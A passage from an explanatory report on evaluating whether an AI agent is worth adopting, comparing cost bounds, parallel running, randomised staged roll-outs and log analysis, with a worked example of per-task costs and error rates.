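Waiting has a cost as well. At 1,000 tasks a year, a three-month delay costs the firm about $17,000 if the agent saves $69 per task. But if the agent's escaped error rate turns out to be 8 per cent instead of 4, each task costs $621 with the agent and $490 by hand, so the same delay avoids a loss of about $33,000. If those are the only two possibilities, waiting is better when the firm puts the chance of the higher error rate above about 35 per cent. This calculation ignores the cost of the trial and assumes that a firm that started at once would not notice the errors within three months.

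### Cheaper ways to find out

A firm that cannot justify a full trial has several cheaper options.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds from known figures | Whether the agent could pay under the best or worst assumptions | Where the result lies between them |
| Parallel running on live work | How often the agent's work is good enough, task by task | How people behave when they rely on it |
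| Staged roll-out in random order | The effect on whole teams, including extra work for colleagues | Small effects, if there are few teams |
| Existing logs of AI use | What people use the agent for, and a rough upper limit on the gain | What would have happened without it |

A firm can work out the best and worst cases in an afternoon. In the invented example, the request, inference and review cost $113 per task. If no draft needs redoing, the agent cuts the cost of the $390 process by a factor of about 3.5. If a professional has to redo every draft, the cost rises to $473 and the firm loses money. That range leaves the decision open. But for a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 30 minutes to review, the agent would save at most $17, so the firm would need more than 2,900 tasks to recover its $50,000, even if no draft needed redoing and the agent let through no more errors than the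 firm's staff.

In a parallel run, a professional and the agent do the same live tasks, and the client receives only the professional's work. At $113 per task, the extra cost for 100 tasks would be about $11,300. Because both do every task, neither gets an easier set, and the firm can see which kinds of task suit the agent. However, reviewers may read the agent's drafts less carefully than in normal use because they know no client will see them. The method is also awkward for agents that send messages or change records, because those actions should not happen twice.

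In a phased roll-out, a firm with eight teams might give the agent to two of them each month, in random order, and compare them with the teams still waiting. Paskov and colleagues list phased roll-outs among the solutions specialists proposed. Half the firm has the agent after two months, so the firm gives up less by waiting than it would in a trial that delays everyone. The comparison also includes queues at the review stage and errors that one team passes to another. The comparison is much less useful if the keenest teams go first, or if waiting teams use AI on their own. With only eight teams, one unusually busy department can distort the result.

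Logs are the cheapest source of evidence, but someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR used an AI model to make these estimates from transcripts and checked the model against only 34 human estimates. On average, the model's estimates were within a factor of two or three of the human ones. Epoch AI applied a similar method to code changes in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both organizations warn that the method overstates the gain in productivity. A firm can use logs to choose which tasks to test first, but it can't use them to confirm a 1.2-fold gain, because the estimates may be wrong by a factor of two.
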